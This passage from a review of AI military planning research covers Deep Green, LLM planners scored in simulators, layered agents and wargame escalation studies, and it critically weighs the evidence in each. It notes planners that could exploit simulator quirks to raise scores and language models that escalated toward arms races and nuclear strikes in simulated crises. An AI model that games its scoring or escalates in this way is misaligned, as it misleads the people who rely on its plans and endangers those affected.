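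The 2012 document describes Deep Green as complete and its technologies as "transitioned to the Army". It gives no specific reason for the smaller sum. Congress and DARPA had also cut the wider budget that year, so the smaller sum does not prove that the programme had failed. But the document does not mention the planned test against a live enemy, which would have been the best check on Deep Green's predictions.

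DARPA also changed its wording about speed. In 2011 it wrote that Deep Green "will radically reduce" the time needed to plan and execute operations, and in 2012 it wrote that Deep Green "has radically reduced" that time. The 2012 claim came without a time, a comparison or the name of an exercise, although a result against the three-minute goal would have been easy to report.

DARPA and its contractors, who had an interest in the programme's success, wrote most of the public record. Their papers are good evidence of what they designed and which parts they had built. Their reports of problems, such as the simulator that could not run the test plans, are also fairly believable because the writers gained little by admitting them. Claims of success without figures deserve much less weight. DARPA reports that military operators used the system in evaluation exercises in 2010, but its budget entries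 do not include the results. DARPA may have withheld detailed results for security reasons.

### What survived

The drawing interface is the part with the clearest later history. Army Technology's *DARPA seeks speech sketch interfaces for C2 systems* reports that DARPA hired the software company Adapx to develop it further in the third phase, and Shephard Media's *DARPA draws upon Adapx for C2 solution* puts the contract at $1.8 million. The result was Sketch-Thru-Plan, which Army and Marine Corps organisations later used for planning exercises and for entering plans into simulators.

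In tests in 2008, Adapx's software correctly identified 73 per cent of symbols from a sketch alone, and 96 per cent of inputs when users could speak as well as draw. In January 2013, 12 soldiers who already knew the Army's main command software entered the same plan in that software and in Sketch-Thru-Plan. After 30 minutes of training, they placed units and symbols 235 per cent faster with Sketch-Thru-Plan. The trial measured how fast they could draw a plan that someone else had made, so it doesn't show whether simulating the plan would have improved it.

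## Simulator experiments with language models as planners

Deep Green relied on officers to write the options and a test team to turn them into code. Language models can do both jobs, and since 2024 several research groups have run model-written plans in simulators. Most of the military experiments cover a single tactical mission, such as crossing a river or bombing a command post, so they provide evidence about the simulation loop at that level but not about the links between levels.

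### From text to a scored plan

In these experiments, researchers give the model the mission, the map, the forces and a list of permitted commands. The model writes a plan in a fixed format that the simulator can read, often JSON, which stores data as labelled fields. An entry for one of the island convoys might name the ships, the action ("sail"), the route, the escorts and the departure time.

A rule checker then rejects any plan with impossible actions, such as using seven escorts when only six exist or unloading a convoy before it arrives. The model repairs the rejected plan and submits it again. Once a plan passes, a simulator runs and scores it. Some studies stop there, while others return the result to the model for revision.

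The model can work out what to fix from a broken rule but not from a success rate of 61 per cent, so it also needs a record of what happened in the runs.

### COA-GPT

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes an early planner of this kind from the US Army's research laboratory. The planner used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and, for some tests, a version that also accepts images. Its instructions included excerpts from doctrine on forms of manoeuvre and on offensive and defensive tasks.

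The test scenario, Operation TigerClaw, runs in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. A force of 16 units, mostly tanks, has to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The model received the exact position of every friendly and enemy unit, which a real staff would rarely have. It could order each unit either to move to a point and fight anything on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. Each unit then followed its order until the battle ended. The game's built-in AI controlled the enemy's ground units, which defended the crossings, and its aviation unit, which flew a fixed patrol.

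People commented on each plan before simulation, and the simulator ran only approved plans. To treat all plans alike, the researchers used the same two comments every time. One told the model to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation unit. The other told it to send only the scout to a certain bridge and to split the remaining ground units into two groups that would advance on the enemy's artillery. Because these comments gave specific tactical advice, the higher scores that followed are evidence that the model could follow good advice, but not that it could have learned the same lessons from simulation results.

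The score rose by 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and fell by 10 for each friendly unit lost and each retreat across a bridge. If a tank crossed and was destroyed just afterward, the net change in score was therefore zero. The objective itself does not appear in the published scoring rules.

For each version of COA-GPT, the researchers generated five plans and ran each one ten times. Even without comments, the text-only version scored higher on average than agents trained on the same scenario by reinforcement learning. With comments, the best version scored 3.4 per cent below a human expert. But COA-GPT lost more of its own units than the other methods, and the expert lost the fewest. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this is because the expert and the trained agents could issue new commands throughout the battle.

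The 50 runs are weaker evidence for the comparison with the expert than 50 independent tests would be, because they repeat five plans ten times each. StarCraft II is mostly deterministic, so runs of the same plan give similar results, and nearly all the variation comes from differences between the plans. With only five plans, a gap of 3.4 per cent could easily have gone the other way.

The methods differed much more clearly in preparation. COA-GPT wrote its plans in seconds, whereas the best earlier method had needed 112,000 simulated battles for training. COA-GPT can also take in a new map or new forces without retraining, although the researchers tested it on only one map. It later became part of the U.S. Army's largest experiment, at Fort Irwin in California, according to the Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*.

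### IFPV: four roles and a trained opponent

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IFPV*, divided the planning among several agents and built a stronger enemy. In their scenario, bombers have to destroy a command centre behind layers of air defences, while fighters escort them and suppress the defences. Four components write and check the plan:

- **Pathfinder** searches for routes that avoid the defences and keeps the most promising ones.
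- **Analyst** runs a quick forecast for each route and estimates the chance of success, the losses and the time needed.
- **Planner** uses the routes and estimates to write a timed list of actions for every aircraft.
- **Validator** applies fixed rules on matters such as ammunition, timing and the order of actions.

If the plan breaks a rule, the system repairs it automatically:

next draft = Planner(current draft, list of broken rules)

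A valid plan then goes to the simulator, ACTS, which represents the battle on a flat map in steps of a tenth of a second. The chance that a weapon hits depends on the distance d to its target and its maximum range R:

p = p₀ × (α + β(1 − d/R)), where α + β = 1

For instance, if p₀ is 0.6 and α and β are both 0.5, the chance is 0.6 at point-blank range, 0.45 at half the maximum range R, 0.3 at R and zero beyond it. A planner could exploit this simplified cutoff, since a route just outside R is perfectly safe in the simulator but probably not in a real war, where planners don't know R exactly. When fighters attack an air-defence unit, it fires more slowly and less accurately for a while, which gives the bombers an opening.

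The enemy in ACTS uses a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to predict where aircraft will go next, and directs its defences accordingly. The researchers trained the model on recorded movements from the simulator, weighting mistakes about bombers more heavily than mistakes about ordinary units. An enemy whose model was trained without this weighting sometimes did worse than one with no prediction model, perhaps because decoys misled it.

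After many runs, the system gives each plan a quality score:

score = λ₁ × success rate − λ₂ × cost − λ₃ × deviation

Cost combines lost aircraft and used ammunition, and deviation measures how far the aircraft strayed from their planned routes. The three λ weights set how much extra risk of failure is worth accepting to save an aircraft, which is a commander's decision. Huang and colleagues do not give the weights' values.

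### Success rates and ablations

In the main comparison, IFPV's planner and four general language models wrote plans for the same mission, and all of them faced the trained opponent:

| Planner | Success, easy setting | Success, difficult setting | Average | Aircraft lost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFPV | 62% | 60% | 61% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 51% | 49% | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44% | 53% | 49% | 1.36 |
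| GLM-5 | 27% | 0% | 13% | 2.25 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 4% | 1% | 3% | 2.29 |

IFPV leads the next-best planner by 11.67 percentage points. The paper's appendix gives the number of runs as 100, but that cannot be true of every figure, because 100 runs can only produce whole percentages and the unrounded results include 1.33 and 50.67 per cent.

If there were 100 runs in each setting, the lead would have a standard error of about 5 points, so random variation in the simulator is unlikely to explain it. But Huang and colleagues do not report how many different plans each planner wrote. If each wrote only one or two, the lead could reflect one plan that happened to be good, even if that plan was run many times. They also do not name the language model behind IFPV's planning roles, and a stronger model could account for some of the lead.

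The abstract reports a 19.4 per cent improvement in mission success and a 41.7 per cent reduction in "operational cost", which is the average number of aircraft lost. Both are relative changes from a separate experiment against a much simpler opponent called No_Brain. The success rate in that experiment rose from 72 to 86 per cent, a gain of 14 percentage points, and average losses fell from 2.28 to 1.33 aircraft.

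The abstract also states that the trained opponent raises the "suppression rate", the share of runs in which a plan fails, by 31.8 per cent compared with a rule-based one. The published comparison of opponents does not support this figure. The average there rises from 66.2 per cent with No_Brain to 71.5 per cent with the trained opponent, a relative increase of about 8 per cent.

The experiment against No_Brain was an ablation study, in which researchers remove one part of a system at a time to see how much it contributes:

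| Version | Success | Aircraft lost | Missiles fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, one step | 72% | 2.28 | 12.0 |
| Without Pathfinder | 65% | 2.41 | 12.0 |
| Without Analyst | 77% | 1.43 | 12.0 |
| Without Planner | 73% | 1.97 | 10.8 |
| All roles | 86% | 1.33 | 9.8 |

Only the full team clearly succeeded more often than a single model. The other versions differed from the single model by 1 to 7 points, which could easily be due to chance with 100 runs per version. Dividing the work therefore seems to help when all the roles are present, and a team that lacks one may gain little. None of the versions leaves out the Validator, so the study does not measure how much the rule checks and repairs contribute.

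### How much the opponent matters

Huang and colleagues also ran the general models' plans against three different opponents: No_Brain, the language model GLM-5 and their own trained model. These are the success rates for three of the planners:

| Plans written by | Setting | No_Brain | GLM-5 | Trained opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Easy | 7% | 67% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Difficult | 4% | 33% | 1% |
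| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Easy | 59% | 100% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Difficult | 55% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Easy | 53% | 53% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Difficult | 65% | 100% | 53% |

In the easy setting, Qwen's plans succeeded in 67 per cent of runs against GLM-5, but in 4 and 7 per cent against the other two enemies. A staff that had tested the plans only against GLM-5 might have considered them workable.

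However, the 67 per cent probably comes from very few runs. All four averages reported for that test are multiples of a third: 66.67 per cent success, 0.67 aircraft lost, 10.00 enemy hits and 62.33 enemy shots. Three runs with two successes would produce these averages, and the other results against GLM-5 are consistent with 3 to 15 runs. GLM-5 was probably still the weakest opponent, since no planner did worse against it than against either of the others, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. Results against the two opponents with more runs differ by at most 12 points.

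Even a moderate difference between opponents can change which plan a staff would choose. In another test with seven plans, Plan 3 did best against an enemy with no prediction model, succeeding in 84 per cent of runs. Against the trained opponent it succeeded in only 53 per cent and tied for last, while Plan 7 came first with 73 per cent.

Huang and colleagues then compared the simulator's ranking of seven plans with rankings by human experts and a language model. The experts' ranking differed from the simulator's only in the order of the top two plans, while the language model's differed more. The paper concludes that static judgement cannot replace simulation, but in this case simulation added little to what the experts could tell from reading the plans. The simulator also ranked Plan 7 last, although the plan with that number had the highest success rate in the earlier test. The paper does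 not make clear whether both tests used the same seven plans.

An opponent also becomes harder to beat when it can consider more replies. *AdvPlan-Bench* (Kapanova, Kanhai and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 150 invented scenarios with a simplified simulator. The planning side won 90 per cent of the time against one random reply, 82 per cent when the opponent picked the best of eight replies, and 70 per cent against a fixed program standing in for a language model.

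On a separate measure of plan quality, though, the opponent with eight replies was harder than the stand-in. The likely reason for the difference is that the simulator strengthens a side whose plan scores well on a coherence checklist, and the stand-in's plans got full marks. A planner could raise its win rate in such a simulator by filling in every section of the plan. Kapanova and colleagues also found during development that changing how a scenario was framed had no effect, because the program ignored the framing when it generated plans. If a convoy simulator ignored the weather in the same way, its users might conclude that their plan works in any storm.

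### Feeding scores back to the planner

Huang and colleagues describe IFPV as a closed loop, but only part of the loop ran automatically. The Planner receives the Analyst's forecasts before it writes a plan and the Validator's list of broken rules afterwards. The scores from the full simulation are used only to rank the finished plans. They note that the resulting report "can also serve as feedback" for improving the planner, but report no test in which the Planner revised a plan after seeing its score. The 61 per cent is therefore the success rate of plans that had passed the rule check but had not been revised using full simulation results. This avoids the bias that comes from revising a plan repeatedly in one simulator, but does not show whether such revision would help.

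*Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (Zhang and Li, 2025) covers the step from simulation results back to planning. Language models read the output of a military simulation, with five cases of ten runs each, and wrote reports that included suggestions for both sides. Three people and three language models graded the reports, and gave higher marks when the task was broken into steps than when the whole report was requested at once. However, layout counted for a fifth of the mark. Zhang and Li also did not run the suggestions in the simulator, so it is unclear whether following them would have improved the results.

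*Agents Play Thousands of 3D Video Games* (2025) describes an automated loop for writing, testing and revising a behaviour tree, a branching set of rules for what a character does in each situation. A language model writes the tree, and a program runs it in the game and turns the statistics into text. A vision-language model also describes the action shown on a small map. The language model uses both the statistics and the description to write the next version.

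*RL-LLM-DT* (2024) adds an opponent that adapts to each plan. In a curling game, a neural network trains until it can beat the current tactic. A language model then receives the record of the defeat, identifies the cause and rewrites the tactic. This repeats until the language model can no longer improve the tactic. The network needed more and more training to win, which suggests that the tactics became harder to beat. For the island, the equivalent would be a simulated submarine commander that trains against each new convoy plan.

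Researchers can also use simulation results to train the planning model. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) describes a StarCraft II system in which one model issues strategic commands and another translates them into game actions. Verifiers check the output of both models, and the system uses records of its games to train them further.

*SAGA* (2026) replans during a strategy game. Every six turns, or sooner in an emergency, one agent compares progress with the current goals and another sets new ones. After each game, an analyst agent writes a post-mortem, and the four most recent shape the guidance for the next game.

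These systems show that the loop can run without people, but they have an advantage over military planners because their plans only have to work in the game that scores them. A tactic that exploits a quirk in StarCraft II still wins the game. Military plans have to work outside the simulator, so a convoy plan that relies on a quirk in a naval simulator may lose the convoy when it is carried out at sea.

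### Limits of a single tactical mission

ACTS is two-dimensional, so aircraft cannot hide behind a ridge or dive to avoid a missile. Each run covers at most 20 seconds of simulated time, long enough for one attack but leaving out supply, repairs and reinforcements. IFPV's planner, like COA-GPT, starts with the enemy's exact positions. Real defenders conceal some of their units, and a staff has to decide how much to risk on uncertain reports.

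The aircraft also follow the plan to the end, even when it has clearly failed. Huang and colleagues chose this so that the test would measure the plan rather than the crew's improvisation. This makes comparisons between plans fairer, but the success rates may be too low for plans that a crew could easily adjust and too high for plans that depend on perfect timing.

The four roles divide the work of one staff. They do not represent levels of war, because no role commands another unit with its own resources and view of the situation. For the island, an IFPV-style system could plan how one convoy gets past one submarine patrol, but the plan could allow for escorts still refuelling after an earlier voyage only if someone had included that fact in the starting data.

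### How often a plan breaks a limit

An average score can hide rare but unacceptable results, such as a strike on a forbidden target. Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) measured such results directly in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*. Their planner uses reinforcement learning, not a language model, but the same test would work for both. The planner plots air strikes in Command: Modern Operations, a detailed wargame simulator, under three firm limits: crewed aircraft must survive, fuel reserves must hold, and no aircraft may enter closed airspace. It can also stand down.

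The researchers trained each method on 8,000 simulated missions and tested it on 200 new variations of each of five scenarios. The method with no built-in limits earned the highest reward but broke a limit in 44 per cent of test missions. Another method can meet a 5 per cent limit on average and still break limits at almost four times that rate in one scenario. The researchers' own method, which may choose only plans that a separate risk model accepts, was the only one whose estimated rate of breaking limits stayed within 5 per cent in every scenario.

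It takes many runs to show that a plan rarely breaks a limit. If a plan breaks a limit 5 per cent of the time, the chance of seeing no violation in n runs is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5 per cent at n = 59. A planner therefore needs at least 59 runs without a violation to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is no higher than 5 per cent. COA-GPT's ten runs per plan would have been too few, because even with no violations the true rate could be as high as 26 per cent at the same confidence level. Bagci and colleagues note that COA-GPT returns plans quickly but does not test how likely they are to break a limit.

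A low violation rate can be misleading, because a planner that always stands down never breaks a limit. Tests should therefore report how often the planner stood down and whether an acceptable plan existed. In the island example, a system that kept every convoy in port would comply with the ban on attacking the enemy's home ports, but the island would run out of supplies.

*AGAMOTTO* (2026), another tactical system, could simulate outcomes in real time or close to it, but generating plans by pure reinforcement learning took prohibitively long. The paper reports that having the planner also learn by imitating examples was promising.

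### Understanding the mission first

COA-GPT received its mission in one sentence, with a tidy list of forces, but a real staff first has to work out the problem from long and partly contradictory documents. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested this step, called mission analysis, at the operational level. The researchers gave 20 language models ten invented crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and checked the resulting briefs against 1,257 requirements written by planning experts.

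The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. Across models, the success rate was 58 per cent for facts stated in a single document and 33 per cent for judgements the model had to infer. The models were good at restating limits they had been given (72 per cent) but much weaker at identifying the decisions the commander would face later (38 per cent). The study did not include briefs by human staffs, so it does not show whether officers would do better.

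About 60 per cent of the failures were omissions, which a simulation loop can miss. If the model overlooks a ban on attacking the enemy's ports, the simulator will not reveal the mistake unless someone has programmed the ban into it. A simulator that counts only delivered tonnes may even score the plan higher for the attack.

Some models also failed to finish their briefs. Content filters cut off all of Claude Fable 5.1's briefs for one crisis and four of five for another. A headquarters that relied on a single model would need a backup for such cases.

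### Claims about the whole chain: sdLM

*Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali, 2026) describes a system that would cover all three levels. One language model, GIPFEL-I, writes campaign plans, and a second, SANDKASTEN-I, tests them in wargames. GIPFEL-I then uses the results to revise the plans, and approved plans go on to tactical systems.

The paper evaluates the two models separately but reports no test of the loop. It does not compare any plan before and after revision, and no tactical system carries one out. A later part of the paper gives a different order of steps, in which the wargame comes after staff officers comment on the drafts and just before the commander chooses.

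SANDKASTEN-I is itself mostly a language model. It tracks the state of the game, but its rulings on outcomes are learned from 45,000 decisions by human experts. Those rulings agreed closely with human umpires, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The score shows only that its rulings match the umpires', including where the umpires are wrong.

A panel of 47 senior officers rated GIPFEL-I's plans 8.42 out of 10 on average, and plans by human experts 7.89. The paper also reports that 47 senior strategists, with the same ranks and average experience as the panel, annotated the model's training examples. If they were the same people, the model was trained on examples its judges had annotated, and their high ratings are weak evidence that its plans would work.

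The forecasting results have a similar problem. GIPFEL-I predicted what would happen within 12 months of major strategic decisions with 73.2 per cent accuracy, while human experts managed 68.4 per cent. But the decisions dated from 1945 to 2020, and the training data included histories and analyses published up to 2026, so the model may have read about the outcomes. Forecasting events that happened after its training data ends would be a much fairer test. The amount of training data is also unclear, because Imanov and colleagues give it as 2 billion tokens (words or parts of words) but report that GIPFEL-I processed 2.048 trillion during training. Both figures can be right only if the model went through the same text about a thousand times.

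## Simulator experiments with layered agents

IFPV's four agents divide the work of a single staff. A layered system is closer to how a headquarters directs its units, because one agent sets tasks, others carry them out, and each has its own view of the situation. Researchers have tried layered systems in board-like wargames, simulated dogfights, video games and computer networks. They often call the upper agent "strategic" or a "commander", but the largest battle in these experiments involves 20 aircraft, so the evidence is about the tactical level.

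A layered system can beat a single-layer one for reasons unrelated to its layers, since it may have had more training or overfitted to one scenario. Whether the lower agents can report problems upward also matters, because some orders will prove impossible to carry out.

### Training the layers

Most of these systems use reinforcement learning, and researchers usually train them from the bottom up. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025), simulated pilots first learn to fight in five stages. Their opponents stay still, then move at random, then follow a script, then use the skill the pilots learned in the third stage, and finally use a mixture of earlier skills. In separate training, the pilots learn to escape. The researchers then hold both skills fixed and train a commander to choose between them.

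The alternative is to train all layers together. The layers can then adapt to each other, but each has to learn while the others are changing. Early in training, for example, a convoy agent that cannot yet steer will lose the convoy whenever the commander orders it to evade. The commander learns to stop giving that order, and may not try it again even after the convoy agent has learned to steer. Hösch, Sestini and colleagues (2026) note in *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* that training layered policies is often unstable and needs more experience than training a single layer.

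Freezing the lower layer solves this only until someone changes that layer. Suppose a commander agent has learned that convoys get through 60 per cent of the time if they wait for escorts and 40 per cent if they sail at once. Better steering software then raises the success rate for sailing at once to 80 per cent. Until someone retrains the agent, it will still order convoys to wait.

Changing the upper layer can also cause problems, because a new commander may order a skill in situations that its training didn't cover, or switch between skills so often that each one starts from a position it wasn't trained on.

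### The Naval Postgraduate School experiments

Black and Darken set out a three-level design in 2024 for Atlatl, a simple wargame played on hexagons. Each level makes different decisions and sees the board in different detail:

| Level | Decides | Sees |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Posture, such as offensive or defensive, and which units go to which area or task | The whole board, roughly (for example, a 20 × 20 board reduced to 5 × 5) |
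| Manager | Where its units should go and what they should do there | The whole board as a 7 × 7 grid |
| Operator | The next action of one unit | A 7 × 7 grid around the unit, with an outer ring that summarises everything farther away |

Only the operators are units in the simulator. The rough views make learning easier but lose information. In the island example, a commander's grid might show six escorts in port but not that four of them are refuelling.

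The 2024 paper tested only parts of this design. In one part, a unit has several behaviours to choose from. A separate model predicts the final score for each, and the unit uses the one with the highest prediction. This scored 62.6 per cent better than the best single behaviour. Adding weak behaviours also helped, probably because some of them work well in rare situations.

*A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (Black and Darken, 2025) tested two levels together. Each trained manager directed three scripted units. The manager picked one of 49 areas, and its units moved there, attacking any enemy within range on the way. Inside the area, they followed the script's ordinary rules for fighting. Each side had six or nine units and scored points for damaging the enemy and holding cities.

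The layered system scored 490 on average against a fully scripted enemy. A team that used only the script scored −1, and a single-layer team, in which reinforcement learning controlled every unit directly, scored −603. The layered system's lead over the scripted team ranged from 131 to 735 points across the five sets of scenarios.

Both trained systems could train for up to 10 million steps, but this does not make the computation equal. If a step is one decision, as is usual, the managers' training covered far more of the game, since each of their decisions lasts several turns. The managers also started with units that could already move and fight. All the agents were still improving when training stopped, so the single-layer team might have narrowed the gap with more training. The comparison with the script is more informative, and it suggests that a trained manager can make simple units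 much more effective.

It is less clear whether the managers could handle a new scenario. Each was trained on ten scenarios and tested on the same scenario seeds (the numbers the program uses to generate maps and forces) against the same scripted enemy. A manager could therefore have done well by learning ten maps and how one opponent behaves.

### Air combat

Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering*, built an early commander agent for dogfights in two dimensions. It assigned each aircraft either to escape or to attack one of the three nearest enemies. The commander helped small teams, but in larger battles wins and losses evened out and more fights ended in draws. They thought this was partly because the commander received information on only three enemies around each aircraft. They left out the results of a single-layer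 system because it did very poorly.

Their 2025 study of the same kind of dogfight compared 16 versions of the commander, each in 1,000 battles of three against three. The best version won 63.7 per cent and lost 16.2 per cent, and the worst won 42.7 per cent. Letting the commander choose a target, instead of always sending the aircraft after the nearest enemy, raised the win rate by 5 to 13 percentage points. When the commander made a separate decision for each aircraft, versions shown two enemies had win rates 6 to 16 points higher than versions shown three.

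Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, moved to three dimensions, with a realistic flight model of two aircraft, the F-16 and the A-4. The commander chose between attacking, getting behind the enemy and defending:

| Battle | Layered system, won / lost | Single-layer system, won / lost |
|---|---|---|
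| 3 against 3 | 90% / 7% | 0% / 98% |
| 5 against 5 | 87% / 9% | 0% / 95% |
| 10 against 10 | 83% / 11% | 0% / 94% |

These results exaggerate the benefit of layers. The layered system's pilots trained in stages, and each later stage and each commander took up to 30 hours of computing. The single-layer agents fought strong opponents from the start. The researchers did not test staged training separately, so the zeros may only show that untrained agents learn little from losing every fight.

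The choice of opponent provides better evidence that the commander helps. The enemy aircraft had the same trained skills but picked among them at random, attacking 70 per cent of the time. The two sides therefore differed mainly in how they chose skills, and the side with a commander won at least 83 per cent of its battles. Random choice is a weak baseline, though. The commander chose to attack 72 to 77 per cent of the time, so a simple rule might have done nearly as well.

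The system trained with three aircraft on each side. It still won most battles with ten on each side, against enemies more aggressive than those in training. But the aircraft and weapons were the same as in training, and the simulation had no missiles. The researchers warn that fixed skills may adapt poorly to new situations.

### Language models as commanders

A language model can take the commander's place without any training in the game. An early example is *Self Generated Wargame AI* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 directed several agents that ran on the weaker GPT-3.5. Each side could win by reaching a control point first or by destroying the other side. GPT-4 assigned a task to each piece, the GPT-3.5 agents suggested changes, and GPT-4 revised the plan until they had no more suggestions.

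The paper concludes that the language models were clearly stronger than reinforcement learning, but its scores are mixed:

| System | Destroying the enemy | Reaching the goal | Surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, with expert notes | 298 | 10,504 | 4,238 |
| Two layers, no notes | 332 | 9,106 | 5,102 |
| RNM-PPO (reinforcement learning) | 745 | 9,102 | 4,985 |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 850 | 7,804 | 5,068 |

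The two-layer system tied with the best reinforcement-learning method at reaching the goal when it had no document of expert advice. It did 15 per cent better with the document, so the experiment supports the advice more than the layers. Sun and colleagues did not test a version in which one language model controlled every piece, and they kept the scenario and the enemy fixed.

*WGSR-Bench* (2025), a wargame benchmark, placed a language model in a layer above rule-based planning functions and concluded that the strategic reasoning of such models is at an early stage. Two experiments from 2026 placed language models in a layer above trained controllers instead.

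Hösch and colleagues, most of them at the game company Electronic Arts, tested layered agents in a game in which two teams of two fight to hold a zone for eight seconds. Every half second, the language model Gemma 3 27B assigned each player on the layered team one of four trained skills: move to the zone, fight, defend the zone or retreat. The layered team won 67.0 per cent of games against a single-layer team and lost 19.2 per cent, with the rest drawn. Against a team run by a hand-written behaviour tree, it won 46.4 per cent and lost 51.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

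Of these studies, this one comes closest to equal training. The four skills took 10 million training steps each, 40 million in total, and the single-layer agent took 30 million, although these figures leave out the computing that went into Gemma. The single-layer players killed about two opponents for every death but still lost because they neglected the zone. A convoy's escorts could fail in the same way if they chased submarines and left the cargo ships unprotected.

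The behaviour tree's success suggests that much of the gain came from people dividing the game into four sensible skills. The language model was also given instructions on when to use each skill, for instance to retreat only at critical health, outside the zone and with a health pack available. The paper describes the system as working "without manual rule engineering", but these instructions are rules written in English.

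The language model may have an advantage against unfamiliar opponents. In 90 games against human teams, its side won 25.6 per cent, compared with 13.3 per cent for the behaviour tree and 1.1 per cent for the single-layer agent. Only 15 people took part, so the gap between the language model and the behaviour tree is uncertain.

Mistral 7B, a smaller model, did less well as a commander. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (Nair and Karim, 2026), it chose one of four tactics every five seconds for a squad of five trained fighters. Against an opponent that switched tactics, the guided squad had a win rate of 24 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for an unguided squad. But 83.8 per cent of the model's 2,430 orders were to surround the enemy. It favoured this tactic whichever opponent it faced, and against an aggressive one the tactic backfired.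 A squad always ordered to surround the enemy might have done about as well. The guided squad had also trained differently from the unguided one, so the model's orders may not explain the whole gain.

### Replacing one layer at a time

The clearest evidence of layers that do not fit comes from computer security. Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, a study partly funded by DARPA and the US Military Academy, divided the defence of a simulated network between two agents. Every five steps, a planner chose which part of the network to defend. At each step, an executor could set up a decoy, disconnect a computer or do nothing. The researchers replaced first the planner and then both agents with a language model. With Llama-3.3-70B, these are the shares of steps in which the attacker disrupted its target:

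| Planner and executor | 15 computers | 100 computers | 1,010 computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trained | 1.22% | 5.10% | 15.20% |
| Language model above trained executor | 16.45% | 3.20% | 9.25% |
| Both language models | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.00% |

On the smallest network, replacing only the planner made the defence about 13 times worse. The executor had trained under a different planner, so it may have received orders in situations it had not learned to handle. On the largest network, three language models of very different sizes produced results as planners that were identical to two decimal places. Either the models gave much the same orders or the orders hardly affected the executor's actions. Across all six models tested as planners, results ranged from 8.40 to 10.85 per cent. The choice of planner therefore made some difference, but much less than also replacing the executor with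 a capable model.

The pair of language models handled all three network sizes without retraining, while the researchers trained the other pair separately for each size. Smaller language models did much worse. With a 3-billion-parameter model in both roles, the attacker succeeded in 14.10 per cent of steps on the largest network.

The study had no single-layer defender, so the language model might have done just as well without a planner. It also did not test a trained planner above a language-model executor, which would have shown how much the executor alone contributes. The attacker followed a script, and each test of a language model covered only 20 episodes of 100 steps. Tests of that size can only produce percentages that are multiples of 0.05. The trained pair's figures include 1.22 per cent, so they must come from a different set of runs.

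### Reports from the lower layers

In most of these systems, the upper agent learns about problems only by observing the situation. The air-combat commander in the two-dimensional study makes a new decision after a fixed number of steps, or sooner if an aircraft is lost, nears the edge of the map or gets into a good firing position. Black and Darken's managers wait to give new orders until all their surviving units have reached the chosen area, so one delayed unit can hold up the others.

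A higher agent that relies on observation also lacks information that only the lower agent has. Gemma was given each player's health and position but not how well the current skill was working. Hösch and colleagues suggest this as one reason why it did not beat the behaviour tree.

Sun and colleagues' system is the only one here in which lower-level agents can object to an order. In one example, GPT-4 ordered a tank to hide, and the tank's agent replied that it should advance because hiding would take it farther from the control point. With a similar objection, a lower-level agent could tell a theatre planner that no escorts are free on day 7. But objections can also be wrong. The tank's agent observed only its own surroundings, and GPT-4 may have ordered it to hide for the sake of the other tanks. Sun and colleagues did not test the system without objections, so their scores do not show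 whether the objections improved the plans.

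## Wargame studies of language models as strategic decision-makers

The "commanders" in those layered systems chose between skills such as attacking and retreating. A model at the strategic level would help decide whether to fight, for what aim and within which limits, and every planner below would work from its decisions. In the island example, it might pass down "destroy the blockading fleet" instead of "land 6,000 tonnes", or leave out the ban on attacking the enemy's home ports. Since 2024, several groups have tested what language models choose in political crises. These tests cover only the strategic level, because no lower headquarters or unit has to carry out the decisions.

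### Eight simulated nations

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early test in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each simulation, one model (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 or GPT-4-Base) played all eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Every day, each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and GPT-3.5 described the consequences. The researchers ran each model ten times from each of three starting points (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack).

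Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and they tended to start arms races. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out, and nuclear strikes were rare. One strike offsets 30 peace offers in the scoring, so even rare strikes can dominate an average. The team's policy brief, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), notes that the most escalatory and unpredictable model, GPT-4-Base, was the only one without training on human feedback. The researchers did not consider it typical of models in use.

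In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argued that users can control this behaviour. They repeated the neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Lowering the model's temperature, which makes its answers less random, cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 per cent and reduced nuclear actions from about six in ten simulations to none.

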